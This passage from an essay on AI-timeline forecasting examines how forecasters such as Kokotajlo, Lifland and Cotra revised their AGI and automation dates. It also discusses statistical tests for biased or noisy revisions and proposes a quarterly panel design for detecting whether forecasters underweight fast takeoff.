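| 2024 | 2027 | 2038, then 2035 and 2032 |
| 2025 | 2028, then end of 2029 and 2030 | 2031, then 2033 and 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough guesses based on the chance he had given for 2040. His forecast of 2030 was for a "point of no return", which may come before AGI, so the apparent 20-year jump in 2020 is partly a comparison of different events.

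Both men moved their dates earlier several times in a row, then later several times, then earlier again. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. If forecasters use all their information as soon as they get it, one revision shouldn't help predict the next. But in 50 of the paper's 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, as they would if forecasters reacted to news too slowly.

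The AI dates provide much weaker evidence. Kokotajlo reversed direction only twice in eight opportunities, but if coin flips had decided the direction of each revision, there would still be a 14% chance of two or fewer reversals. For Lifland, who reversed twice in seven opportunities, the chance would be 23%. The two also work together, so their records aren't independent.

Kokotajlo may have moved his dates later without changing his mind about how far away AGI is. In December 2022 his median implied a wait of about four and a half years, and in January 2026 it implied nearly five. A forecaster who saw roughly the same chance of AGI every year would produce this pattern, as would one who habitually puts AGI five years away.

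The reasons for a revision also matter. In 2022, Lifland moved his forecast earlier after underestimating AI's scores on MATH and MMLU, which suggests he had expected too little progress. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the 2025 shift to later dates mainly to better modelling of automated research, not to new evidence.

### One piece of news, several revisions

In early 2026, new AI systems led several forecasters to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

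On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The next month, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

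Cotra's other main forecast hardly moved. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters thought this a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right again to Cotra, who still expected research judgement and creativity to be hard to automate. An organiser who recorded only the two published figures of 10% would have missed the doubts in between. Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with the human brain, had given a median date of 2050 for AGI.

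Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) reports another upward revision, raising the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The post cites Opus 4.6 and other recent models, along with demonstrations of AI completing software projects that would take people months or years.

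These four forecasters revised their forecasts in the same direction within a few months, but they were reacting to many of the same systems and measurements, so their revisions count as close to one in a test of bias. LEAP's panellists answered soon afterwards and had seen much of the same news, so their answers don't add a fully independent revision.

### How many separate revisions are enough?

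If upward and downward revisions are equally likely and similar in size, five separate pieces of news will all move a sound forecaster the same way one time in 16, and six will do so one time in 32. An organiser who wants less than a 5% chance of accusing a sound forecaster therefore needs at least six separate revisions, all in the same direction.

A milder bias takes far longer to find. If 70% of a panel's revisions go up, the organiser needs about 47 separate revisions to detect the bias, the same number as with settled questions. With one important piece of news every three months, that would take almost twelve years. The organiser could shorten the wait by asking about things with different causes, but not by asking every week, because most weeks bring no important news.

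Random variation in people's answers makes the test harder. The Redwood Research post describes its guesses as unstable on reflection. If Lena usually thinks 8% but happens to write 12% one month, she will seem to revise up by four points and then down by four. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that, for AI agents too, two consecutive changes share the noise in the answer between them, which pushes the changes in opposite directions. This noise could hide the slow reactions that Nordhaus found.

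AI forecasters are easier to test because an organiser can ask them hundreds of questions. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The score measures whether a model's starting forecast predicts how the model will revise it. If high forecasts tend to go higher and low ones lower, the model is reinforcing its initial view. If forecasts tend to move back towards the middle, the model may have overreacted earlier.

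### Too much movement or too little

A forecaster can also revise forecasts too much or too little without consistently revising them up or down. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how far someone's forecasts move with how much more certain they become. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast probability, *p*. Uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

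Suppose one forecaster goes from 20% to 60% and back, twice. The movement is 4 × 0.4², or 0.64, but the forecaster ends up no more certain than before. Another forecaster rises from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points, so the movement is 0.025 while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The panel overreacts if results like the first are typical across many questions, and reacts too slowly if results like the second are.

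The rule holds only on average, so one question can't show either fault. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes how to test a set of forecast histories by checking whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty about when an automated coder would arrive should fall on average, but might grow if slower progress than expected spread the likely dates over more years.

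None of these tests catches a forecaster who ignores the news. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance every quarter never revises, so there are no predictable revisions to find, and no movement or fall in uncertainty to compare. The organiser has to ask such a forecaster what evidence would change the 1%, then check whether the forecast changes when that evidence arrives.

### A panel that uses both tests

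An organiser could combine the tests in a panel that meets every three months:

1. Ask each panellist for the chance that AI will do better than human researchers on month-long projects by the end of 2028, and for the chance of a threefold acceleration by the end of 2032 with and without that success. Ask for the overall chance of acceleration on a separate page. Half the panel, chosen at random, should see that page first.
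2. Show panellists any mismatch and let them decide which answer to change. Keep the original answers, because the direction of the corrections is the evidence about underweighting.
3. Name a few results that could arrive before the next meeting, such as a new METR estimate of how fast AI is improving. Panellists give the chance of each result and the forecast they would make after seeing it or not seeing it. These possible forecasts must average out to today's forecast.
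4. Repeat the questions with the same people and the same wording. Part of any change in the AI Futures Project's dates, for example, could come from its new assumption about political delays.
5. Have panellists name the main reason for each revision, and mark whether it was news, a corrected mistake or just more thought. Group revisions that share a piece of news and count each group once.
6. Ask a few questions again after a week in which nothing important has happened. The differences measure how much of an ordinary revision is noise.

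The third step can expose a problem at the first meeting. Suppose a panellist gives acceleration a 10% chance and thinks METR is 50% likely to report faster progress. They would raise their forecast to 30% if it did and stay at 10% otherwise. On average, they expect their forecast to be 20%, ten percentage points higher than it is today. They can raise today's forecast, or explain why they would raise it by less after such a report or why they should lower it without one.

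When the result arrives, the organiser can compare the promised revision with the actual one. If METR reports faster progress and the panellist goes only to 15%, the promise may have been careless, or the report may have contained other news. But if panellists repeatedly move less than promised after separate pieces of evidence for acceleration, and as far as promised after evidence against it, the organiser has good reason to think the panel underweights fast takeoff.
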